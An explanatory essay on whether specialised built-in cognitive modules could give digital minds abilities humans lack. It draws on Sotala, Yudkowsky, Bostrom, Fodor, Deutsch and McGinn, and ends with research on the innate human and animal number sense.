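# Could Built-In Mental Faculties Give a Digital Mind Abilities That Humans Lack?

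## What is claimed, and what is a cognitive module?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It might be an upload, meaning a human mind copied into software, or an artificial general intelligence built from scratch, which need not resemble a human mind. Most writing on how such minds could surpass people concerns speed, memory and copying. These are quantitative advantages, which let a digital mind do what humans can do, but faster, more accurately or on a larger scale. A few writers also claim that a digital mind could have specialised faculties that no human has. It would then have a qualitative advantage, the ability to do or grasp something that humans cannot.

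The favourite example is number. Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the University of Helsinki and an associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described it in a passage that he cut from a paper as redundant and that later appeared in the online discussion of his draft, *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*. Citing the developmental psychologist Susan Carey, Sotala wrote that two-year-olds know what "one" means but not the other number words. They learn "two" six to nine months later and "three" some months after that, and soon afterwards they work out counting in general. A creature with general intelligence but no grasp of number could not think about mathematics, and so could not have many of the thoughts that science depends on. Sotala used this as a model for a digital mind that designs new faculties for itself, which might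 let it think thoughts that we cannot, roughly as we can think thoughts that the creature cannot.

One commenter on the draft thought counting was the wrong example and suggested blind mathematicians and geometry instead, or subitising, the ability to see at a glance how many things are in a small group. Blind mathematicians don't support the argument well, though, because they do geometry without the sense that seems made for it.

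### From number to efficiency

The number story does not appear in the published paper, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, where Sotala (2012) argues from efficiency. He defines a mental module, also called a cognitive module, as a part of a mind that specialises in processing a certain kind of information. He holds that specialised modules work much better than general-purpose ones, because a general method has to search among infinitely many possible solutions. Computer science has many problems of this sort, which nobody can solve efficiently in general but which become easy in special cases with helpful structure.

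Searching a telephone directory is an example. If a million names are in random order, finding one means reading through them, perhaps to the end. If they are in alphabetical order, a search that halves the remaining names at each step needs about twenty steps. This search is faster because it relies on a regularity in the list, so it is useless on a shuffled list, which lacks that regularity.

Sotala took the psychological side of this from evolutionary psychology. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) explains the reasoning in more detail. Any system that draws inferences could draw endlessly many. The light that reaches an eye is compatible with countless arrangements of objects, and the speech a child hears is not enough to determine the grammar of the language. A mechanism with a narrow task can have information about that task built in, so it never has to consider most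 of the possibilities. Psychologists have proposed human modules for face recognition, language, spatial orientation, number, fear, disgust, detecting cheats and many other things.

The next step is specific to digital minds. A mind with access to its own source code could alter how it thinks. It could make thousands or millions of copies of itself, try a different change on each, test the copies over a long period and delete the ones that turned out worse. The changes could include new modules for particular tasks. Sotala suggests that such a mind might eventually outperform biological minds in any domain, even on hardware no better than a brain. Improvements to the module that designs other modules would matter most, since every later module would benefit.

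"Outperform" is a weaker claim than the cut paragraphs needed. Both ways of searching the directory find the same name, so an argument from efficiency supports only a quantitative advantage, unless the general method is so slow that in practice it never finishes. The published paper does not say when a method becomes that slow. It comes closest to a difference in kind when it discusses new sensory modalities, meaning perceptual systems that extract stable features from changing input. Vision, for example, recognises a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light. Sotala gives a sense for computer code as an example of a possible new modality.

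### Yudkowsky's list

That example, and much of the surrounding picture, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. His chapter *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002, printed in 2007) argues against the search for a single principle behind intelligence. It describes the mind as a "supersystem" of interdependent parts, many of which specialise in internal functions rather than tasks in the outside world. He compares these parts to the heart, which supplies oxygen and does not itself chase prey, though a person without one would die rather than just hunt slightly less well.

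Yudkowsky argues that evolution would have left the human set of parts incomplete. Natural selection builds complex structures only through small steps that are each immediately beneficial, so it cannot make two changes that help together but do harm separately. By his figures, modern humans have also existed for only 50,000 to 100,000 years, which is long enough for selection to adjust quantities but hardly long enough for it to build a complex new faculty for anything only modern humans do, such as programming.

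He also argues that complex adaptations must be nearly universal within a species. If an eye needed five independent genes and each occurred in 20% of people, only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye, and selection could not maintain the design. If he is right, we should not expect to find a rare human with a whole extra module, and people everywhere should lack roughly the same modules.

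The chapter then lists the advantages that "minds-in-general" probably could have over human ones. There are ten:

- New sensory modalities. Programmers have no sense for machine code and fall back on abstract reasoning and compilers, so a mind with such a sense might program better than people do while having rather little general intelligence.
- A blend of deliberate and automatic thought, as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov could write search programs that fed straight into his intuition about the board.
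- Deeper introspection, reaching the processes that form memories, allot attention and reinforce skills, together with the power to change them.
- The ability to absorb new hardware.
- "Agglomerativity", by which Yudkowsky means that minds could share thoughts, memories and skills directly, until the line between a group and an individual blurred.
- Hardware with different strengths from those of neurons, such as very precise calculation and long recursive procedures.
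- Serial speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while chips execute billions of steps.
- Freedom from evolved tendencies that no longer serve us, like a taste for chocolate over lettuce or boredom at tax time.
- Everything that evolution never hit upon, a catch-all for designs that no gradual path leads to.
- Recursive self-enhancement, in which each improvement makes the mind better at improving itself.

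Perhaps four of the ten entries concern faculties that humans lack: new senses, blended thought, deeper introspection and the catch-all. Absorbing hardware and running fast are clearly differences of degree. Yudkowsky did not sort the list this way, and people who cite it as evidence for superiority in kind should probably say which entries they mean.

He also did not believe that anyone could reach general intelligence by adding up a separate subsystem for each kind of problem. His example of that approach was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997. It played strong chess, but its method was quite unlike the human one and does not carry over to anything else. A new faculty would therefore matter only if the rest of the mind could use what it produced. Another passage that Sotala cut from his paper gives an example. Meteorologists run weather simulations outside their heads,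 inspect a small portion at a time, and rebuild a partial model in thought. A mind with the simulation integrated into it might take in all the relevant details together, as people take in a picture.

### Bostrom's quality superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known version of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

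Bostrom concedes that the notion of quality superintelligence is "somewhat murky", since nobody has experience of intelligence better in quality than the best human kind. He explains it by comparing humans with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than humans do, yet they cannot make long-term plans or reason abstractly nearly as well as humans. Chimpanzees and dolphins do not reach human abilities even after intensive training. Many of those abilities are well developed in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, so the size of human society cannot explain all of the gap, which leaves brain architecture to explain the rest. On his account, a quality superintelligence is at least as far above humans as humans are above those animals.

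He reasons from there, and from people who lack one narrow ability while their others stay intact, to "possible but non-realized cognitive talents". No human has these talents, but a system with no more computing power than a brain could gain enormously from them. He then makes the module argument, using language as his example where Sotala used number. Without the modules for complex language, he says, *Homo sapiens* might have been just another species of ape. If we gained some new set of modules that gave a comparable advantage, "we would become superintelligent."

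This is bolder than Sotala's published claim. Bostrom thinks there are likely to be intellectual problems that no group of ordinary humans, however large, could solve, and he speculates that philosophy has made such unsteady progress because the human cortex is unsuited to it. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, defines a quality superintelligence more modestly, as one that carries out tasks humans cannot manage in practice. The notes also list dedicated machinery as a software advantage of digital minds, which could have something like our visual system for domains where we must rely on slow general reasoning.

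The analogy with language shows only that one set of modules (if language does depend on modules) once made a very large difference to one lineage of apes. Another set of that importance may not exist, and Bostrom assumes one does for the sake of argument when he writes "were we to gain". There may be many more such steps above us, or language may have been the last big one, because a mind that can represent anything in sentences can eventually work out most things.

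In a later paper, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Sotala restates Bostrom's idea in a form that someone could in principle measure. He points out that in Bostrom's examples the animal or the impaired person has the same opportunities to observe and learn as everyone else, but still performs worse. He therefore asks how much better than humans an AI could become at learning, from small amounts of data, which actions serve its goals. This question is clearer, but it is about a difference of degree and leaves out the thoughts that humans could never think.

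### Strict modules and loose ones

All of this depends on the word "module", which has at least two meanings in psychology. The strict one comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) listed nine features typical of modular systems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) goes through. The most important is encapsulation, which means that the system cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because whatever produces the illusion has no access to what the viewer now knows.

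Fodor's modules are also innate, fast (finishing in half a second or less), and automatic, so an English speaker cannot choose to hear English as mere noise. Each module deals with a restricted subject matter, occupies particular neural circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways, and has intermediate steps that introspection cannot reach. Its outputs are "shallow", which rules out highly theoretical concepts such as that of a proton. Fodor counted a system as a module if it had most of these features to an interesting extent. He thought that perception and language were modular in this sense, but that reasoning and the forming of beliefs were not.

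The number argument faces a problem under the strict definition. A mechanism for seeing at a glance that one heap is bigger than another might be a Fodorian module. But the grasp of number that mathematics needs is slow and deliberate, and it draws on whatever else the mathematician knows, so it looks like the sort of thing Fodor said was not modular.

Sotala used the loose definition, functional specialisation, which he took from Barrett and Kurzban. For them, a module is anything that has a specialised function and processes information accordingly. It need not be fast or automatic, and it may draw on information from all over the mind, just as an internet search engine has one narrow job and access to the whole internet. The form of a module's input determines its domain. For instance, a system that judges how many objects there are accepts only representations that an earlier process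 has already divided into distinct objects.

Barrett and Kurzban argue that even rules of logic are specialised. *Modus ponens* lets us infer Q from "if P then Q" and P. They say it is specialised because it works only on statements of if-then form and can't be applied to a melody or a face. Most people would call it general because those statements can be about any subject. If Barrett and Kurzban are right, what we call general intelligence is a collection of specialised mechanisms, some of which have very wide application.

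A module in this sense need not have a fixed place in the brain. Barrett and Kurzban compare the brain to the inside of a stereo, where each wire has its function but wires with different functions cross and overlap, so cutting out a three-inch square would not remove exactly one function. A module also need not have a genetic blueprint. They claim only that it develops reliably, through the interaction of genes and environment, when a child grows up in a normal environment. Much of the information that goes into it may come from that environment.

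Critics complain that such a loose definition has no content. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) report the charge that evolutionary psychologists have replaced their original claim with a banal one that applies to everything. The charge has some force for the argument about digital minds. If every working part of a mind is a module, then "a digital mind could have new modules" means little more than "a digital mind could run new programs", which nobody would dispute. Barrett and Kurzban think researchers should ask what a system computes and from what inputs, rather than whether it is modular. That seems right here too. A claim about a new module becomes interesting when someone specifies the module's inputs and outputs and explains why the mind could not get the same result another way.

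Barrett and Kurzban also had in mind mechanisms that natural selection had shaped over many generations. The argument about boundless possibilities still applies to a module that a digital mind has recently designed, but such a module hasn't been tested in the world for long, so there is less assurance that it works.

### Innate, built in, learned

"Innate" is harder to define than "module". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* reviews four proposals. An innate trait might be one that the genes specify, one that develops invariantly, one whose development is buffered against disturbance (canalisation), or a psychological disposition that the environment triggers. Each proposal has shortcomings, and some writers would rather drop the distinction between innate and acquired.

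As a working definition, a faculty is innate if its owner has it without having learned it from experience of the thing it deals with. An innate faculty can appear after birth, as adult teeth do. An innate sense of number, for example, would not come from practice with numbers, even if other things had to happen before it appeared.

The definition fits digital minds less neatly. Sotala counts copying and the transfer of skills among their advantages. Suppose a program learns to judge quantities through long training, and an engineer then copies it. The copy can judge quantities from the start without ever having practised. The faculty is therefore built into the copy, even though the original had to learn it and has the same machinery.

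In humans, reading is the clearest case of a specialised faculty that has to be learned. Writing was invented far too recently for natural selection to have produced a faculty for it, yet practised readers recognise familiar words quickly and involuntarily, much as they understand speech in their own language. Barrett and Kurzban consider three possible explanations. The system for recognising objects may develop just as it would have in a person who lived before writing, and happen to accept letters as input. Years of reading may reshape that system. Or heavy practice may split off a new module that handles only text, which they find plausible and even likely.

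If reading and object recognition share one system, brain damage should take away both together, whereas a separate module for text could fail by itself. Some people do have disorders of reading and writing but otherwise normal minds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists dyslexia among the standard examples of selective impairment. This favours a separate mechanism but doesn't prove there is one, because reading has many stages and trouble at any of them could look much the same to an observer.

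Expertise may be a wider case of the same thing. Sotala retells the story of a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house because the kitchen fire felt wrong to him. Moments later, the floor collapsed into a burning basement he had not known about. He could not explain his decision and at first attributed it to extrasensory perception. It emerged in a later interview that the fire had been too hot, too quiet and too little affected by water to match what he expected of a kitchen fire. His judgement had three of Fodor's marks of a module, since it was fast, specialised and closed to introspection, and he had acquired it through experience of fighting fires.

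The argument about digital minds combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that a mind with the right specialised faculty can do things that a mind without it cannot. The second is that such faculties have to be innate or built in. Reading supports the first claim and counts against the second. Sotala's own illustration does much the same, because the two-year-olds in it start without "two" and "three" and learn them over some months.

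The reasoning from boundless possibilities does not show that specialized faculties must be built in either. It shows that a learner needs some predisposition, but that predisposition might be broad, such as a tendency to divide scenes into objects or to look for repeating patterns, and a faculty for number or text could grow from it. A defender of built-in faculties could answer that some faculties do not develop this way. Chimpanzees and dolphins taught by humans have had plenty of experience without acquiring human abilities, and there may be faculties that humans likewise cannot acquire through experience.

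In full, the argument needs these premises:

1. Specialised faculties do work in human thought that general intelligence would not do without them. On the loose definition of a module this is close to trivial, so the premise has to name a particular faculty, such as number, that an otherwise intelligent mind could lack.
2. The lack of such a faculty can close a whole field of thought. A mind without number would be shut out of mathematics, and not just slow at it.
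3. Learning, general reasoning and outside tools cannot make up for the lack, which is why the faculty must be innate or built in. If they can, humans could acquire or imitate whatever the digital mind has, and its advantage would shrink to one of speed and convenience.
4. There are possible faculties that humans lack and that would matter about as much as number or language. Yudkowsky's account of evolution gives a reason to expect gaps in the human set, but no reason to think that any of them is this large.
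5. A digital mind could come to have such a faculty, because engineers designed it, because the mind redesigned itself, or because the faculty formed in training without anyone having planned it.
6. Therefore a digital mind could do or grasp things that no human can, however much time and help the human had.

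## When would an advantage be qualitative rather than quantitative?

The word "can" has several meanings in the conclusion that digital minds could do or grasp things that no human can. Most people can multiply large numbers on paper but not in their heads. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, though physicists understand it well. A digital mind might surpass us in one of these senses but not the others, so it helps to name each one and say what evidence would support it.

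A digital mind would have an advantage in *computability* if it could compute something no human could, even with unlimited time and paper. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no step-by-step method can decide, for every formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether the formula is provable. A machine that could decide this would have the advantage. A long run of correct answers wouldn't prove that it could, because an ordinary program can store any finite list of answers. We would also need a well-tested theory of how the machine did it.

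An advantage in *feasibility* would mean that the digital mind does something humans could do in principle but never in practice. For example, one way to test whether a logical formula is always true is to write out every combination of true and false for its basic statements. With 30 statements there are just over a billion combinations, which would take a person 34 years of nonstop work at one per second. A computer can do this quickly. Such evidence is easy to collect, but whether a task is infeasible for humans depends on the deadline, the number of people and their equipment, so anyone who claims such an advantage should state all three.

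A digital mind would have an advantage in *native concepts* if it had, as a basic concept or percept, something that humans must build up indirectly or lack altogether. In an excerpt reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom contrasts seeing with doing textbook geometry. Working out a three-dimensional scene from the light on two retinas takes an enormous amount of computation but feels effortless because the brain has machinery for it, whereas geometry problems feel hard because we have to reason them out.

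Correct answers alone can't show that a mind has a native concept, because slow reasoning could produce the same answers. It would be better evidence if the mind recognised complicated new cases about as quickly as simple ones and used what it recognised in the rest of its thinking. With an artificial mind, researchers could also look for the intermediate steps of a calculation, or disable the supposed faculty and see which abilities get worse.

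Finally, an advantage in *teachability* would mean that the digital mind grasps something that nobody could teach to a human. The evidence would have to be a long record of able, willing people failing to apply the idea to new cases, despite good teachers and plenty of time, while the digital mind applied it and made predictions that came true. Even then, someone might later find a better way to teach it.

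A person blind from birth can learn the physics of colour thoroughly, so lacking a percept does not by itself make a theory unteachable.

### The universality objection

A common objection is that minds can differ only in speed and memory, because anything one computer can do, another computer or a person with a pencil can also do. This objection starts from the idea of an effective method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines by four conditions. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions. If followed without error, it gives the result in a finite number of steps. A human can carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil. Doing so requires no insight or ingenuity.

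Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules, and argued that such a machine can carry out every effective method. He also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other such machine by following a stored description of it. Modern computers follow the same plan.

According to the Church-Turing thesis, Turing machines can carry out every effective method. The objection depends only on the converse, that every Turing machine program is an effective method, which is easier to establish. Such a program is a list of exact instructions, so a human with enough paper can work through it. A digital mind is a program running on a computer, so a patient human given the same inputs could reproduce all its outputs. No digital mind on ordinary hardware can therefore have an advantage in computability. Neither it nor the human can solve problems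 that no program can solve, such as generating the digits of most real numbers, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than programs.

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, extends the argument from computing to understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces the passage. Deutsch says that if we lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means that we lack something else, Deutsch argues, he is in effect claiming that the world is not explicable, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". Deutsch thinks people are universal explainers,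 able to explain anything that has an explanation, and he guesses that a true AI would be one too.

In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch applies this to specialised hardware. Suppose that love or mathematical insight depends on a particular part of the brain, and somebody is born without that part. It would normally exchange electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so a device that computed the right signals could replace it and give the person the ability.

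With this answer, Deutsch grants much of what the module argument needs. The person lacked the ability before getting the device, and nothing in his reasoning implies that thinking hard would have made up for that lack. He gives a reason to think that humans with added parts could match a digital mind, but the module argument is about humans as they are now.

Deutsch also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone changed it neuron by neuron. If so, ape and human brains can both be universal computers, even though an ape will never learn to read. Deutsch attributes the difference to software, and denies that any other software could explain things that human minds cannot. But the universality of the hardware doesn't show whether better software could explain more.

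Universality also leaves open how long a computation would take. In a 2012 paper that argued for new modules on grounds of efficiency, Sotala cites estimates of the computing power needed to run a mind, one of which is 10^14 operations per second. A human performing one operation per second would need about three million years to reproduce one second of that mind's thought. Deutsch acknowledges that solving some route-planning problems (the "travelling salesman" kind) would take longer than the universe will last, but he does not regard such limits as differences in what a mind can understand.

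Memory raises a similar difficulty. One participant in the discussion of Deutsch objected that a truly universal machine has unlimited memory, that no human does, and that limited memory also limits which concepts a person can entertain. Another answered that we can make more memory when we need it. That is true of storage, but a person has to read a fact in a notebook before they can think with it.

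The most serious gap concerns which ideas come to mind. A universal machine can run any program it is given, but the theorem does not cover who will think of the program. A person could copy out every step by which a digital mind arrived at a new theory of physics, but only after the digital mind existed and someone had written down its code. Bostrom similarly argues in a note to *Superintelligence* that someone with an IQ of 85, and perhaps a gifted chimpanzee, could learn to carry out the steps of a Turing machine, but that neither would come up with general relativity.

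Copying the steps also wouldn't amount to understanding them. An effective method by definition requires no insight, so although humans can carry out every such method, they may gain no insight from doing so. The standard illustration is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces sensible replies without understanding a word. A participant in the discussion gave a more everyday example. He could have learned the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic in kindergarten, but he would not have known what they were for or been able to work out one he had forgotten.

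Deutsch could fairly reply that he means something more than computation by "explanation." But then Turing's work doesn't support his claim, which rests instead on the record of human science. That record is impressive and includes many things that once looked inexplicable, but it can't include anything humans are unable to explain, so it is weak evidence that humans can explain everything.

### Direct and indirect reach

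Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach removes part of the disagreement. A system's direct reach is what it can do with its current abilities. Its indirect reach also includes what it could do after developing new technology, including new kinds of mind. Bostrom argues that his three forms of superintelligence, based on speed, collective organisation and quality, have the same indirect reach because any one of them could eventually build the other two. Humans share that indirect reach if we can build a superintelligence at all.

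Each form has a different direct reach. A fast mind is best at long chains of steps that have to be done in order. A collective is best at work that its members can divide up and check separately. Bostrom thinks that a mind of higher quality could solve some problems that are out of reach for the other two in practice, such as those that need new ways of representing things, or those with many interdependent parts that can't be checked one at a time. For example, he doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which one genius wrote alone. He admits that he can't say what all these problems are. People have had little reason to list tasks that nobody can do, and we may be unable even to conceive of some of them.

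Deutsch's thesis and the module argument could both be true, because the thesis is mostly about indirect reach and the module argument is about direct reach. We might be unable to think a certain thought, yet able to build something that thinks it or to alter ourselves until we could. Our inability would still be a disadvantage, and it could last a long time.

If we built the digital mind, we could use its answers but might not understand them. A company could use predictions from a machine with an idea that can't be taught to humans, even if no employee understood why they came true. Someone would have to change to grasp the idea. One of Deutsch's critics in the online discussion accepted that he might come to understand anything if his brain were slowly augmented, but doubted that this later self could explain it all to his present self.

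### The case for fixed limits

Several philosophers hold that human understanding has limits that no amount of time or effort would remove. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* begins with his remark that if humans are part of the organic world, we should expect their understanding to have "fixed scope and limits", as any natural object does. Fodor calls this condition epistemic boundedness.

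The philosopher Colin McGinn gives the most detailed version in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He says a type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. He compares this with perception, where it is hard to deny that different species perceive different properties and that none perceives them all. McGinn believes human minds are closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness, and he later added free will, the self and meaning.

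Vlerick and Boudry (2017) explain in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that, for closure, the obstacle has to lie in the mind itself. We can't observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but that isn't closure, because no other creature in our position could either. The obstacle must also hold in principle and be complete.

McGinn also proposes a mechanism, in which we understand things by dividing them into simple elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine. This method works well for chemistry and grammar, but he says it fails for conscious experiences because they are not made of brain parts in that way. The philosopher Diana Pérez observes that part of McGinn's case depends on a modular conception of the mind, and she finds that part inconclusive. Using McGinn to support the argument about digital minds therefore partly assumes what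 that argument is trying to establish.

Chomsky's distinction is hard to apply because we can't easily tell an unsolved problem from a mystery. If a question has gone unanswered for two thousand years, we may be unable to answer it, or we may just need another fifty years. His argument from biology is right that a brain with a particular structure must have some limits, but those may be limits on what it can do unaided. Human eyes can't detect ultraviolet light, but physicists still discovered it and built detectors for it.

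The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals because a monkey can't even ask about electrons, whereas people can state the questions that supposedly lie beyond them. Chomsky and Fodor both stress that humans can understand an unlimited number of sentences, and Dennett thought this made it awkward for them to deny that humans could understand the sentences that give the solution. One possible reply is that a reader can understand each sentence of a proof and still not see why the proof works. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* defends McGinn by distinguishing closure that involves language from closure that does not, and argues that the analogy holds for the second kind.

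Vlerick and Boudry's objection seems to me the most useful one for the question about digital minds, because it separates two kinds of understanding, having an accurate theory of something and finding a theory intuitive. A person can have either without the other. People found the theory that the sun goes round the earth intuitive, and it was false. Quantum theory says that a particle can be in a superposition of two locations, which may never feel intuitive to anyone, yet physicists use the equations to predict results accurately. McGinn's evidence is that the link between brain and consciousness bewilders us, but this shows at most that the true theory would lack intuitive appeal, not that we couldn't find it.

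Intuitions also change. Vlerick and Boudry cite the observation that the ideas of a moving earth and of deadly organisms too small to see once seemed as absurd as quantum mechanics does now. They argue that McGinn has not proved that human minds are closed to some things, but they don't claim to have proved that human minds are open to everything.

Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism doesn't apply to McGinn, who insists that consciousness has a natural, scientific explanation but that humans happen to be the wrong kind of creature to find it. Deutsch still needs an argument that whatever can be explained can be explained by humans. His complaint that limits on human understanding are arbitrary is stronger. Nobody has a reliable way to tell which questions lie beyond us, and a person who accepted a limit too early would stop looking for an answer.

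Deutsch's own view is also hard to test. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people can't total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they too could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, barring brain damage, if they wanted to and picked up the surrounding culture. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. A believer in universality can therefore blame any failure to learn on weak motivation or missing background. If someone claimed that a digital mind had an idea humans couldn't be taught, the believer could make the same excuse.

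Humans can have an accurate theory of something without finding it intuitive. It is therefore more plausible that a digital mind would have native concepts that humans must learn than that it would have concepts humans can't be taught. We can easily imagine a digital mind that finds superposition as obvious as we find the solidity of tables. It would probably do better physics, but humans might still be able to write down, test and use its theories.

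### Do tools count?

The size of these advantages depends on what we count as part of a human. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his memory, because he always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts what he finds there. By the same reasoning, a person who always carries a calculator has a faculty for arithmetic, and a digital mind with an arithmetic module has little advantage over that person.

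Sotala replies that we can take in only a small part of a tool's content at a time, as with the weather simulation, so we easily miss subtle errors. Similarly, he writes in his published paper that any visualisation of software covers only a small part of the product.

Otto's notebook works well as an example for Clark and Chalmers because Otto can use an address as soon as he reads it. A calculator is nearly as good an example, since it takes two numbers and returns one. A weather simulation produces millions of numbers, and the important information is in how they relate to one another. AI Impacts, again quoting Bostrom, gives the capacity of human working memory as four or five chunks of information. A tool's user can consider only that much of its contents at once and has to take the rest in turns.

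A comment on *Superintelligence 5* asked whether a larger working memory would be much better than a sheet of paper, which already lets us store as many items as we like. Paper is almost as good if the mind only stores the items, but it can't compare or rearrange them for us. Comparing every item with every other involves 10 pairs for five items and 36 for nine. Trying every possible order involves 120 arrangements for five items and 362,880 for nine. Another participant suggested that human working memory may be so small because the processing required grows with the number of items, in which case a digital mind would also need more processing to use a larger one.

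A tool cancels the advantage of a built-in faculty when its user can ask a short question and use the answer as it is. It reduces the advantage much less when the useful information is spread across the tool's contents and the user doesn't know where to look. Calculators built into language models raise the same issue.

### Multiplying two 20-digit numbers

Multiplication is a good test case because the method is familiar. To multiply 47 by 86, we multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other. With place value included, the four products are 42, 240, 560 and 3,200, which add up to 4,042. Two 20-digit numbers require 20 times 20, or 400, such products. At two seconds each, these take about 13 minutes, and adding them up might bring the total to half an hour. The work is tedious but routine on paper, yet few people could do it in their heads, because the two numbers alone contain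 40 digits and working memory holds only a few chunks.

A digital mind that gave the answer instantly would have no advantage in computability, since the method on paper always works. It would have no advantage in teachability either, since children learn the procedure at school and many can learn that it works because each number is the sum of its digits, each multiplied by a power of ten.

Whether a human can do a task depends on the tools and time available. The multiplication is practically impossible for an unaided human, but a human with paper can do it in half an hour, so in that comparison the digital mind is only faster. A billion such multiplications would take one person with paper about 57,000 years, but a human with an ordinary computer could still do them.

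It is harder to tell whether the digital mind has a native concept that we lack. Its speed is not evidence either way, since a pocket calculator multiplies quickly and has no concept of number. Stronger evidence would be if the mind saw immediately that a claimed product was wrong, or noticed while working on another problem that one long number was a multiple of another, as we notice that two coats are the same colour.

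Sotala's imaginary creature, which is generally intelligent but has no grasp of number, could also do this multiplication. It would need a table showing which marks to write for each pair of digits, and rules for where to write them. After 400 products and a lot of adding, it would have the right 40 digits. But it would not know that they stood for a quantity, and it would never think of multiplying to work out how many tiles would cover a floor.

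## What sense of number are humans and other animals born with?

Human babies a few days old respond to differences in quantity, and so do many animals that never learn to count. In *The Social Relevance of Numbers*, Macchinizzi, Felisatti and Rugani (2025) describe lionesses that were less willing to approach the simulated roars of three strangers than those of one. Mosquitofish can tell a group of 4 from a group of 8, but not from a group of 6 or 7.

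### Two systems

Psychologists usually attribute these abilities to two systems, which Lisa Feigenson, Stanislas Dehaene and Elizabeth Spelke described in a 2004 review, *Core Systems of Number*. The first, parallel individuation, tracks separate objects, as if the mind opened a file for each one. An infant who sees two biscuits go into a box can keep each one in mind and notice if only one comes out, without having any idea of "two". The system is exact, but it can track only three or four objects at once.

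The approximate number system estimates and compares larger quantities without counting. It has no fixed upper limit, but it is imprecise. Its errors follow Weber's law, which means that how easily we can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio, not on the difference between them. Telling 80 from 160 is about as easy as telling 8 from 16.

The division is older than these names. *Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number?* (Núñez, 2017) traces it to an 1871 report that people grasp a few items in a single act of attention. By the 1940s, psychologists had concluded that a different, less precise process handles larger groups.

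Core knowledge is the theory that infants start with a few innate systems, for objects, agents, number and space. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core Knowledge*, say that each system has signature limits that researchers can use to recognise it across tasks, ages, species and cultures. With the object system, for instance, infants expect objects to hold together, move along unbroken paths and not affect each other at a distance. The signature of the approximate number system is its dependence on ratio. If babies, fish and adults all find close ratios hard, that is only weak evidence that they share a system, because telling apart levels of brightness or loudness also depends on ratio (Weber's law).

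The approximate number system clearly counts as a module under the loose definition, and researchers can describe its accuracy with an equation.

### How precise is an estimate?

Suppose someone glances at a group of *n* dots many times and estimates the number each time. In the standard model, the estimates form a bell curve centred on *n*, with a standard deviation of *w* times *n*, where *w* is the person's Weber fraction. A smaller *w* means more precise estimates.

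Asked which of two groups is larger, the person picks the one with the larger estimate. The difference between the two estimates also forms a bell curve, and its standard deviation is *w*√(n1² + n2²). The chance of choosing correctly is therefore

P(correct) = Φ( |n1 − n2| / (w√(n1² + n2²)) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. When the groups are equal, x is 0 and Φ is 0.5, which is a coin toss.

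For 16 and 20 dots, with *w* at 0.15, the difference is 4 and the square root of the sum of the squares is about 25.6. Multiplying 25.6 by 0.15 gives 3.84, and dividing 4 by 3.84 gives 1.04. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(1.04), or about 85%. For 160 and 164 dots, the difference is still 4, but the square root is about 229, and the chance of a correct answer falls to 55%.

| Groups to compare | Correct with w = 0.15 | Correct with w = 0.01 |
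|---|---|---|
| 16 and 20 | 85% | nearly 100% |
| 160 and 200 | 85% | nearly 100% |
| 160 and 164 | 55% | 96% |
| 160 and 161 | 51% | 67% |
| 1,600 and 1,601 | 50% | 52% |

Making estimation finer does not make it exact, although the right-hand column might suggest otherwise. Any *w* above zero leaves some pair of neighbouring numbers that the person can hardly tell apart. In this model, accuracy at telling neighbours apart drops below 75% at around 7 when *w* is 0.15, and at around 105 when *w* is 0.01.

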